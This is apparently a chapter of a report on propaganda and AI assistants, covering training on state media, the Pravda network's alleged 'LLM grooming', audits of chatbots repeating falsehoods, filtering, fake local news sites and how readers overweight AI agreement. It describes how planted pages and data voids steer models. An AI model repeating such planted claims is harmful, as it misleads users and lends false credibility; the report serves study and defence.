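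The team then gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on state-media articles. After as few as 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. The change carried over to other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

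Commercial models showed the pattern expected from this experiment. Nine people compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and in 75.3% of comparisons they rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable than the English one. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's main language were also more favourable to its government where the media were less free. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the audits on current models and again found a strong link with press freedom. The newer models had memorised much more of the state-media text.

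The researchers acknowledge that the 37-country comparison is only a correlation. People who live under censorship may also write more favourably about their government in blogs and forums, which models learn from too. The experiment with Llama 2 is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the training text and measured the result. It shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from state media. The researchers also measured how favourable the answers were, and an answer can be favourable without containing a false statement.

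### What the answers can show about intent

None of this shows that Chinese officials set out to influence AI. State media had a human audience long before chatbots existed, and their articles would end up in training text even if nobody had planned it. Waight and colleagues conclude that governments now have a stronger incentive to use media control to influence AI, but their study can't establish whether any government has practised LLM grooming (publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it).

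A slanted answer is equally weak evidence of what the developer intended. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek was more biased in English than in Chinese. Training text alone would probably produce the opposite pattern, because the Chinese government's position dominates text in Chinese. The study suggests that the developer may have trained the model to promote that position abroad, but only as speculation, and it can't rule out other explanations.

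Evidence of intent would have to come from outside the answers, such as from internal plans or payments to publishers. Web page text hidden from human visitors but readable by crawlers would also be suspicious, although its author might be trying to influence search engines.

### Fact-checks as training text

Accurate pages can get into training data the same way false ones do. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

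*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight state-sponsored influence operations, collecting 2,268 responses. The models rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, but only 76% of the others. They repeated the falsehood in 3% of all responses and left it unclear whether the claim was true in another 16%. A single published fact-check could be enough to turn an unclear answer into a clear rejection.

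Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random and may prefer prominent ones, which newspapers are also more likely to refute, so some of the 17-point difference may not be due to the fact-checks. The overall rejection rate of 81% also implies that fact-checkers had covered only about 18 of the 63 fabrications. More convincingly, the models used the particular vocabulary of published corrections when the corrections had appeared in time for their training, though the study presents that analysis as exploratory.

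If the effect is real, Velkar should publish a plain statement that it has never recalled the K4. Companies seldom deny rumours that few people have heard, because a denial spreads them, but without one a model may have no text from which to learn that the recall never happened.

### Filtering and its costs

The main remedy is to remove false text before training. Meta told NPR that it filters the data its models learn from, and Tilde has described in detail how it tried to remove Russian propaganda.

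Tilde first blocked websites by address, using lists of propaganda and disinformation sites that authorities such as Latvia's media regulator have banned. This method takes few resources and is fairly precise, but it misses articles copied to other sites. The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text.

They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups, using a statistical method based on which words tend to occur together, and deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. If these were of average length, they contained roughly 4 billion tokens, about 40% as much as all the Latvian text in the collection.

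Sorting by topic can't separate propaganda from its refutation, because both use the same words. A Russian-language fact-check about the war would probably go into the same group as the claim it debunks, and so would reporting by exiled Russian journalists. So the filter may have removed some of the text that would have helped the model reject the propaganda. It must also have removed harmless material, such as articles on medieval history. The model's knowledge of these subjects now comes mostly from text in other languages, which has its own biases.

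A more selective filter could look for known state-media passages, much as Waight and colleagues did in CulturaX. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, could extend this search to many more governments. The filter would still miss reworded propaganda, and it would delete accurate state-media reports along with false ones.

Training a model for one side's readers also does not guarantee that it will resist the other side's claims. *Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four models built on Google's Gemma 3 on ten disputed narratives about Ukraine. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly. The study found that the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the format of the question mattered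 more than which community a model was meant for. Developers who have filtered out propaganda therefore still need to test the model in every language its users speak, including the language of the propaganda.

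## State and partisan propaganda: what audits of assistants show

Auditors test whether assistants repeat propaganda by asking about claims they know to be false and counting the answers that accept the claims. In published audits, that share has ranged from 5% to more than a third. Several of the audits investigated the suspicion that a group of websites called the Pravda network publishes falsehoods to get them into AI answers.

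### The Pravda network

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign manipulation online, was the first to detect the network and described it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The network's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, is from Crimea and had been building news aggregators since 2011. Viginum traced 147 early sites, many named after Russian and Ukrainian places. Another 41 followed in 2022 for Russian speakers in Ukraine. The first sites called Pravda, which is Russian for "truth", appeared in June 2023 and targeted readers in Western countries that supported Ukraine.

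The network copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates it by machine and publishes it on sites for dozens of countries. It does no reporting of its own. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The articles appear in more than fifty languages, including Welsh, Māori and Scottish Gaelic. One false story can therefore appear on dozens of sites and look widely reported.

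Few people visit these sites, which averaged 31,000 visits a month in November 2023. The American Sunlight Project concluded that much of the material was meant for language models and called the practice LLM grooming.

Links to the network have also spread to better-known websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to it on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four in five were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so the network's claims could plausibly reach assistants this way. But a link doesn't show who added it or that the sentence it supports is false. Many of these pages are biographies or chronologies of the war, and an ordinary editor might have mistaken the site for a local news agency. On X, DFRLab found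 153 user-written fact-checking notes that linked to Pravda sites, mostly to identify the material as false, so counting links alone would overstate the network's success.

### Evidence of intent

In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now makes propaganda in Moscow, told a round table there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI" (Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*). He has also boasted that his websites had infected about 35% of the world's AI, according to UTS (2025), a commentary by the media researcher Alena Radina of the University of Technology Sydney.

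So at least one propagandist wants to influence models. That is weaker evidence about the Pravda network, because Dougan's boast concerned his own websites and it was Shevchenko who founded the network. His 35% is also suspiciously close to the error rates that NewsGuard, an American company that tracks online falsehoods, had been publishing about chatbots. He may have turned a critic's statistic into a boast. Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

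Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, reports that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots' answers to support their own claims. This shows that they value an assistant's agreement, although they could quote a convenient answer without having planted anything. Sadeghi also cites Vladimir Putin's complaint in 2023 that Western models ignore Russian culture. This is less relevant because Putin went on to promise more resources for AI research, which is a different remedy from planting text.

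The small number of readers also suggests that the network is aimed at AI models, but copying and translating by machine costs so little that the operators may not need many readers. The network had been growing for nearly a decade before ChatGPT appeared, and even its newer sites might be aimed at people who use search engines.

### Four audits

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of responses, often with links to the network's articles. That August NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims in the news more generally, and they repeated the claims in 35% of responses (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025).

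In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues entered 13 prompts into each of four chatbots eight times, half the time from Manchester and half from Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's March report, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about secret biological laboratories.

NPR worked with NewsGuard on the most recent of the four audits, in July 2026. The audit covered 15 falsehoods pushed by Russia, China or Iran that had first appeared since December 2025. For each one, the auditors wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

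| Audit | Chatbots and material | Counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 Pravda claims | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 responses | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 chatbots, false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NPR with NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions | Repeating the claim or giving a muddled answer | About 25% |

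### Why the figures differ

NewsGuard presented its 35% rate of false answers as a near doubling, from 18% in August 2024. Over that year the chatbots gained web search, and their refusals fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining responses were correct, correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, which is a real deterioration but much smaller than a near doubling.

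The choice of falsehoods can change the result just as much. NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, found that ten leading models repeated false claims from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, 31.75% of the time. A month later, its figure for false claims in the news was 18%. The models could hardly have improved that much in a month, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in questions.

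Differences in the falsehoods tested can't fully explain why Alyukov's team found a much lower rate of responses supporting them than NewsGuard had in March, though. The five prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 160 of the team's 416 responses. Only 21 of the 416 supported a falsehood. Even if all 21 had been answers to NewsGuard's prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 13%.

Some of the remaining difference may come from which chatbots each audit included. NewsGuard's reports give examples from You.com, Meta and the French company Mistral, none of which Alyukov's team tested. Results also varied among the four chatbots the team did test, with Gemini 2.5 Flash giving 14 of the 21 false answers. Publicity may also have mattered, since developers had several weeks after NewsGuard's March report to block Pravda sites or correct particular answers.

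The two sides also disagree about NewsGuard's method. Alyukov and colleagues object that its March report did not include a full list of prompts or a coding scheme. They also say it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and mixed claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. Sadeghi says NewsGuard modelled its prompts on real users, such as a voter or a worried parent. Outsiders can't settle this without the full prompts and answers. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells AI companies a stream of debunked claims to use as a safeguard.

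Auditors have trouble scoring muddled answers. NPR checked whether each response began with a direct correction, whether it analysed the claim accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A response that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, and one that met none was a complete failure. NPR classed the rest as muddled and counted them as failures too.

When the auditors asked Meta AI about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who supposedly stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine never published the story, but a fake video had imitated it. Meta AI did add, in the sixth paragraph of its answer, that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, the University of Zurich researcher, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they help someone who first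 has to scroll through the disinformation.

Alyukov's team recorded only whether a response confirmed the falsehood, so they would probably have judged some muddled answers more leniently. Of the 30 responses that linked to Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim, about a third presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", and none of those counts towards the 5%. In the study of 63 state-sponsored fabrications, counting unclear answers as failures would raise the rate from 3% to 19%.

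A broader definition of failure can produce a much higher failure rate. In May 2026 the company Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions that it had put to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers to election questions failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Most of the failed answers therefore contained no factual error.

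Timing also matters. Radina retried two of NewsGuard's prompts in the autumn of 2025, months after the claims had become public, and ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims with links to fact-checkers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots earlier, when there was often little reliable material to find. From February 2026 its reporters put a neutral question to several models just before publishing each fact-check, and they recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact doesn't report how many answers were correct, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Many of the errors also concerned fake or mislabelled pictures, which are harder for a model to check than a written claim.

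The 5% figure from Alyukov's team is based on 416 responses to only 13 prompts, so a different set of prompts might have produced a noticeably different result. For three of the four chatbots, repeating a prompt changed the verdict only 3% to 4% of the time, so the repetitions added little information. NPR's sample of 15 falsehoods is also small. None of these audits can show that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because no two used both the same questions and the same scoring.

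### Chatbots, summaries and search engines

To put the 25% failure rate in context, NPR ran the same questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. It counted a page of search results as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. For this comparison, it counted AI answers as failures only if they didn't challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

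The chatbots did better even though search engines needed only one sound link on the first page to pass, whether or not a user would click it. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods. Bing's failed to debunk most of them, but that result is based on few summaries, because Bing showed one for fewer than half of the 30 questions.

AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. Anthropic's Claude cited such sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a falsehood. The sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been so few good sources on those subjects that Claude both cited poor ones and got the answer wrong.

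Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The first objection has some merit for muddled answers, but the comparison with search excluded those answers, so it isn't affected. The second is right about the limits of audits, which start from known falsehoods and so can't show how often ordinary users encounter them. The companies could help by publishing aggregate data on what people ask, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend.

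Microsoft replied that its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google said it had also already updated some of its responses. These fixes help people who later ask the same questions, but retesting those questions can't show whether the product has improved in general.

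Full Fact tested the models through the interfaces that developers use, which OpenAI said wasn't the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. OpenAI also objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Two of the three Gemini models in the trial were from the older 2.5 generation. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had published its corrections, so the retest doesn't show what the website would have answered on the first day.

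### Grooming or data voids?

Sadeghi and Alyukov's team both find that chatbots do well on events that reputable media have covered thoroughly, and poorly where coverage is thin. They disagree about what this implies. Sadeghi argues that Russia is deliberately corrupting AI models by exploiting these gaps in coverage, known as data voids. Alyukov's team argues that the voids are the main problem, and that chatbots cite Pravda because they can find no better sources.

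Alyukov's team reasons that if grooming had worked, links to the Pravda network would have turned up across all kinds of prompts. Thirty-four responses contained such links, almost all of them from Copilot. Fourteen answered NewsGuard's very specific prompts, and 20 answered prompts based on obscure Pravda stories. Prompts about the three widely debunked claims produced no links.

This is good evidence against the idea that the network has contaminated AI answers in general. It is weaker evidence against a deliberate campaign, because even a determined groomer would succeed mostly on subjects that few other sources cover. The researchers reply that an operator looking for these data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. But an operator who publishes 10,000 articles a day doesn't need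 to look for data voids, since some of the articles will fill them anyway.

Propagandists can also create a data void themselves. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen, who did not exist. Before the attack, searches for the name led mainly to a 19th-century Danish immigrant to America, so the false story had almost no competition. You.com and Meta's chatbot repeated it. Sadeghi considers this a textbook case of exploiting a data void. Inventing the instructor did create one, but the propagandists may not have been thinking of AI, because a name also makes a false story more convincing to human readers.

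Less widely spoken languages also have data voids. Sadeghi reports that tests by *The Times* of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The audits by Alyukov's team and NPR were in English, so their more reassuring results may not apply to people who ask in those languages. The *Nature* study of state media also found that answers varied with the language of the question.

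Wack's working paper found, according to NPR, that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Both sides of the dispute could claim this result, since flooding the web adds questionable sources and a data void is a lack of reliable ones. A test would have to vary the two separately. If false answers became more common as copies multiplied, even on a subject with plenty of reliable pages, then flooding works by itself. If extra copies made a difference only where reliable pages were missing, the void would be the main cause.

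In laboratory experiments with poisoned document collections, extra planted passages helped the attacks and extra correct ones hindered them. Published fact-checks provide a rough test of what one more reliable page can do on the web. After Full Fact debunked a fake photograph of a broken aeroplane window, every model that had called it real corrected its answer. But two Gemini models still called a fake image of the Earth from space genuine after the fact-check of that image appeared.

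The dispute is also about how the falsehoods reach an answer. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has retrieved it, but that doesn't show the model absorbed anything in training. Auditors could test for that by asking the same questions with web search switched off. They could also compare Kremlin claims that the Pravda network copied with similar ones it missed. If chatbots repeated both equally often, the network's copies would be making little difference.

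NewsGuard's follow-up in May 2025 came close to making that comparison. Some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the Russian claims, now with links to other propaganda outlets. Sadeghi concludes that a falsehood published through dozens of fronts will almost inevitably reach chatbots' answers. The result also suggests that the Pravda copies may have been unnecessary, because chatbots could pick up the claims from the originals.

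None of these tests would show what the operators intend, though if they chose subjects because AI answers on them were weak, that would be some evidence of their intent.

### A fake witness and a paid think tank

Breaking news can open a data void for a day or two. On 20 October 2026, just after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. The research company Graphika connected it to Storm-1516. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes NewsGuard tests in which Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the false claim by the next morning.

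The question was whether anyone had accused Talarico. A video did contain an accusation, so a bare "no" would also have misled the reader. An accurate answer would have said that the accusation came from an unverified video by an unknown account. The AI Overview linked to pages that didn't mention the matter, so a reader who checked them would have found no support for the answer, but wouldn't have learned where the claim came from.

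Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, doubts that Storm-1516 was mainly targeting chatbots. It may simply have benefited from them. That seems likely, since the video reached a huge human audience first. Storm-1516 had also succeeded with people before, when its stories about Ukrainian officials buying yachts and villas with Western aid reached prominent members of the US Congress.

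An Israeli-funded campaign provides much better evidence of intent. In August 2026 *The Guardian* reported that the campaign had tried to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments through the website of a fake American think tank. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* summarises the findings. The site published a hundred "reports" in nine days, 73 of them within two days. They totalled more than half a million words, and none named an author. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington, traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

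Nobody has published a comparable payment trail for the Pravda network. The Israeli case shows an attempt and its cost, but not that any chatbot changed its answers. The reports consisted largely of arguments, so the clearest falsehood is the think tank's claimed identity. An assistant that cited it as an American research institute would be repeating a government's arguments and attributing them to someone else.

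### Sites posing as local news

American candidates now openly try to influence AI answers. Dustin Lloyd, who ran in a Democratic primary for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic facts about him. He published a page of questions and answers on his campaign website, and the chatbots later used it to describe his policies, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). A reader who followed the link would see that the information came from the candidate.

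Other people hide that connection. Chatbots are more likely to refer to local news articles than to national ones, and rarely include articles behind a paywall, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). A free website that looks like a local newspaper therefore has an advantage, particularly in a district where the real newspaper charges for access or has closed.

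Less than two weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, citing the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that the Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten supposed local news sites that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight connected them to a larger group of 37 sites, which mostly promoted Democrats.

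ChatGPT cited at least one of the ten sites in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which shows that assistants can avoid them. The test was small and focused on competitive races, so ChatGPT probably cited the sites much less often in answers about the election as a whole.

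NPR couldn't establish who runs the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, as did JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates the sites promoted. McCann may have had the most detailed plan for affordability, but the sites were deceptive because they presented an advertisement as a newspaper's judgement. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, told Huo that posing as a news outlet is deceptive.

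Partisan sites posed as local newspapers before chatbots existed. Columbia Journalism Review (2024) describes the practice as more commonly associated with conservative groups, such as the Metric Media network, but says it had since spread across the political spectrum. Storm-1516 has done the same with its "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post," which chatbots took for real local papers in NewsGuard's first audit.

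A site can become a major source for assistants without any disguise. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former Google employee, built Ballot Brief, a website with AI-written profiles of thousands of candidates, and hoped that chatbots would use it. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that in tests by *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Ezrick's own data showed that Microsoft's AI systems referred to it more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

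Some of the profiles were wrong, though Ezrick wasn't trying to deceive anyone. One said that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had supported a bill that passed before he took office, and another merged two California candidates both named Robert Garcia. Copilot repeated the mistake about Husted to the *Post*'s reporters, according to a summary of the investigation by the Chinese news site ifeng. Someone who wanted voters to believe a falsehood about a minor candidate could try to get it onto a page that Ezrick's software reads, without dealing with a chatbot directly.

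## What an assistant's agreement is worth, and what readers take it to be worth

An audit can count how often assistants repeat a falsehood, but the damage also depends on how much weight readers give the answer. To judge whether they give it too much, we first need to work out how much it deserves.

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and evidence E,

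likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence (the prior odds) by this ratio gives the odds after it (the posterior odds). A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### Counting one page four times

The numbers in this example are invented. Before reading anything, the kettle's owner assumes that one recall rumour in 20 is true, so the odds on a real K4 recall are 1 to 19. She then searches and finds the planted page. Suppose a search turns up a page like this for 60% of real recalls and 20% of false rumours. The ratio of those rates is 3, so the odds become 3 to 19, and the chance of a real recall rises from 5% to about 14%.

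Next she asks an assistant, which fetches the same page and repeats it. It would have given this answer whether or not Velkar had recalled anything, because the page exists either way. Once she knows about the page, therefore,

P(answer | recall, page) / P(answer | no recall, page) = 1,

and the chance stays at 14%. The same is true of a copy of the page on another site, and of a second assistant that reads either version. But if she counts the page, the copy and the two assistants as four independent sources, each with a ratio of 3, she multiplies the odds by 3⁴, or 81. The odds become 81 to 19, and she is 81% sure of a recall on evidence that justifies 14%.

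If she hasn't seen the page, she learns from the answer that such a page exists. The answer is then about as good evidence as the page itself, and she should count the two as one source. This is harder to do when the copy looks more respectable than the original, as when a journal paper cited one of the bixonimania preprints.

### What checking adds

Some assistants check a claim before repeating it, for example by looking at the regulator's recall list or noticing that nobody else has reported the recall. Their answers tend to differ depending on whether the claim is true. Suppose an assistant endorses 90% of true claims and 25% of planted ones. It is then 3.6 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a planted one (90/25), so its endorsement raises the chance of a real recall from 14% to 36%. If it declines to endorse the claim, the ratio is 10/75 and the chance falls to 2%.

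But the 25% is an average, and an adversary can choose topics on which the assistant does worse. The kettle firm can pick a data void, ask the assistant about it and publish more pages until the assistant repeats the firm's claim. If the assistant endorses 80% of planted claims on such topics, the ratio is only about 1.1, and the assistant's agreement raises the chance that a claim is true from 14% to 15%.

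| Evidence, as the reader counts it | Combined ratio | Chance of a real recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| The page | 3 | 14% |
| The page and an assistant that only repeats it | 3 × 1 | 14% |
| The page and an assistant that endorses 25% of planted claims | 3 × 3.6 | 36% |
| The page and an assistant that endorses 80% of planted claims | 3 × 1.1 | 15% |
| The page, a copy and two assistants, all wrongly treated as independent | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 81% |

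An assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to which of these rows applies. In premise-checking tests by Wang and colleagues, where nobody had published pages supporting the falsehoods, Gemini 3 Flash with web search accepted true presuppositions about Wikidata facts roughly 12 times as often as false ones. That ratio would make its agreement strong evidence that a claim is true, but it may not hold for planted falsehoods.

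The owner usually can't tell whether she is asking about a topic someone chose for its weakness. If she thinks it equally likely that the assistant endorses 25% or 80% of planted claims like this one, she should use the average, 52.5%. That makes the ratio 1.7 and the chance of a recall about 21%.

### Asking a second assistant

A second assistant helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If the first assistant has checked and endorsed the recall, the chance that the recall is real is 36%. If a second assistant, equally accurate and independent of the first, also endorses it, the chance rises to 67%. But if the second also endorses 80% of the planted claims that fooled the first, the chance rises only to 39%.

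Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Nobody had planted those errors, and two assistants that have fetched the same page have one more reason to agree.

Having one model review the others doesn't necessarily help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several AI agents read a shared feed and could accept a rumour by drawing an unverified connection between its items. They accepted it more than half the time, both when they took a majority vote and when a judge model reviewed their reports, even though the judge could read the original material.

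### The illusion of consensus

People tended to count one source several times even before AI assistants existed. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments with 240 American adults each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

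The table shows how many points higher the first two groups scored than the third, in this experiment and the later ones.

| Material | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with participants asked about the sources first | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, only participants who had said that different sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
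| News articles on a bear seen at a school | +23 | +4 |

Participants gave almost as much weight to one expert cited four times as to four experts. Most could pick out the experts they had read about, so they hadn't simply overlooked the names. The fourth row is less clear than the others. The six-point gap wasn't statistically significant, but that comparison involved only about 80 people and could easily have missed a real discount.

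Believing an expert because several people quote them can be reasonable. If four journalists each checked the expert's reasoning before quoting it, their agreement would be some evidence for the claim, just as an assistant's is when it checks. To make it less likely that readers were assuming such checks, Yousif and colleagues used essays by students, who couldn't have verified a claim about Swedish tax, but the effect persisted. They concede that readers may still have assumed the students picked the most persuasive source. Readers can easily assume the same of an assistant.

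The bear experiment is more encouraging. When only one student claimed to have seen the animal, participants gave little extra weight to four articles quoting that student. People might be equally careful about a kettle recall, which also either happened or didn't. But the bear articles named their witness, whereas an assistant's answer may not make clear that all its evidence comes from one page.

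Agreement among AI advisers sways people too. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people in Japan predict outcomes such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, with advice from one, three or five AI models that were each right 70% of the time. Participants made better decisions with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers all agreed, participants relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to go along. The advisers were simple prediction models trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that, on factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and furthest when most of the AI agents agreed.

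### Believing an assistant that is wrong

A reader needs some idea of how often an assistant is wrong to give its answer the right weight. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn this from experience. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. People in a trial run had got these questions right about half the time. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some of the AI advisors always to argue for the correct answer and others always to argue for the wrong one.

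When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. An assistant that always argues for the wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of zero, because its support for an answer proves that answer false. Participants without feedback still gave its support at least as much weight as that of an assistant that was always right.

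Jones and colleagues also found that people followed AI advisors more often than human ones, 83% of the time against 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The first of their four experiments used psychology students. Reasoning puzzles also differ from news, because a participant could in principle work out the answer, while the kettle's owner can't work out whether a recall took place. She is also unlikely to learn that the recall was fictitious, because nothing will happen to show her.

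People who can't judge the answer themselves may be even easier to mislead. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in which 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants who received wrong AI advice answered correctly about a third as often as those without advice, but were more than twice as confident.

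People also trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when its information is "ridiculously wrong", according to research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar described in McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). Offering people a way to verify the answers could restore some scepticism, but Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) reports that only about half of the 477 adults in the experiment used it.

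### False explanations and AI fact-checks

An assistant usually gives reasons for its verdict. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) collected 23,840 judgements from 1,192 people who saw AI assessments of information. False assessments were more persuasive when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. The kettle firm's story about the loose handle is already such an explanation, and an assistant only has to repeat it.

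*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of AI fact-checks on 2,159 Americans. Participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true, and said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some also saw ChatGPT 3.5's fact-check of each headline, and others saw one written by people. The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points. The ChatGPT fact-checks made no significant difference, although ChatGPT had correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines.

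It did much worse on true headlines. It confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by about 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by nine points.

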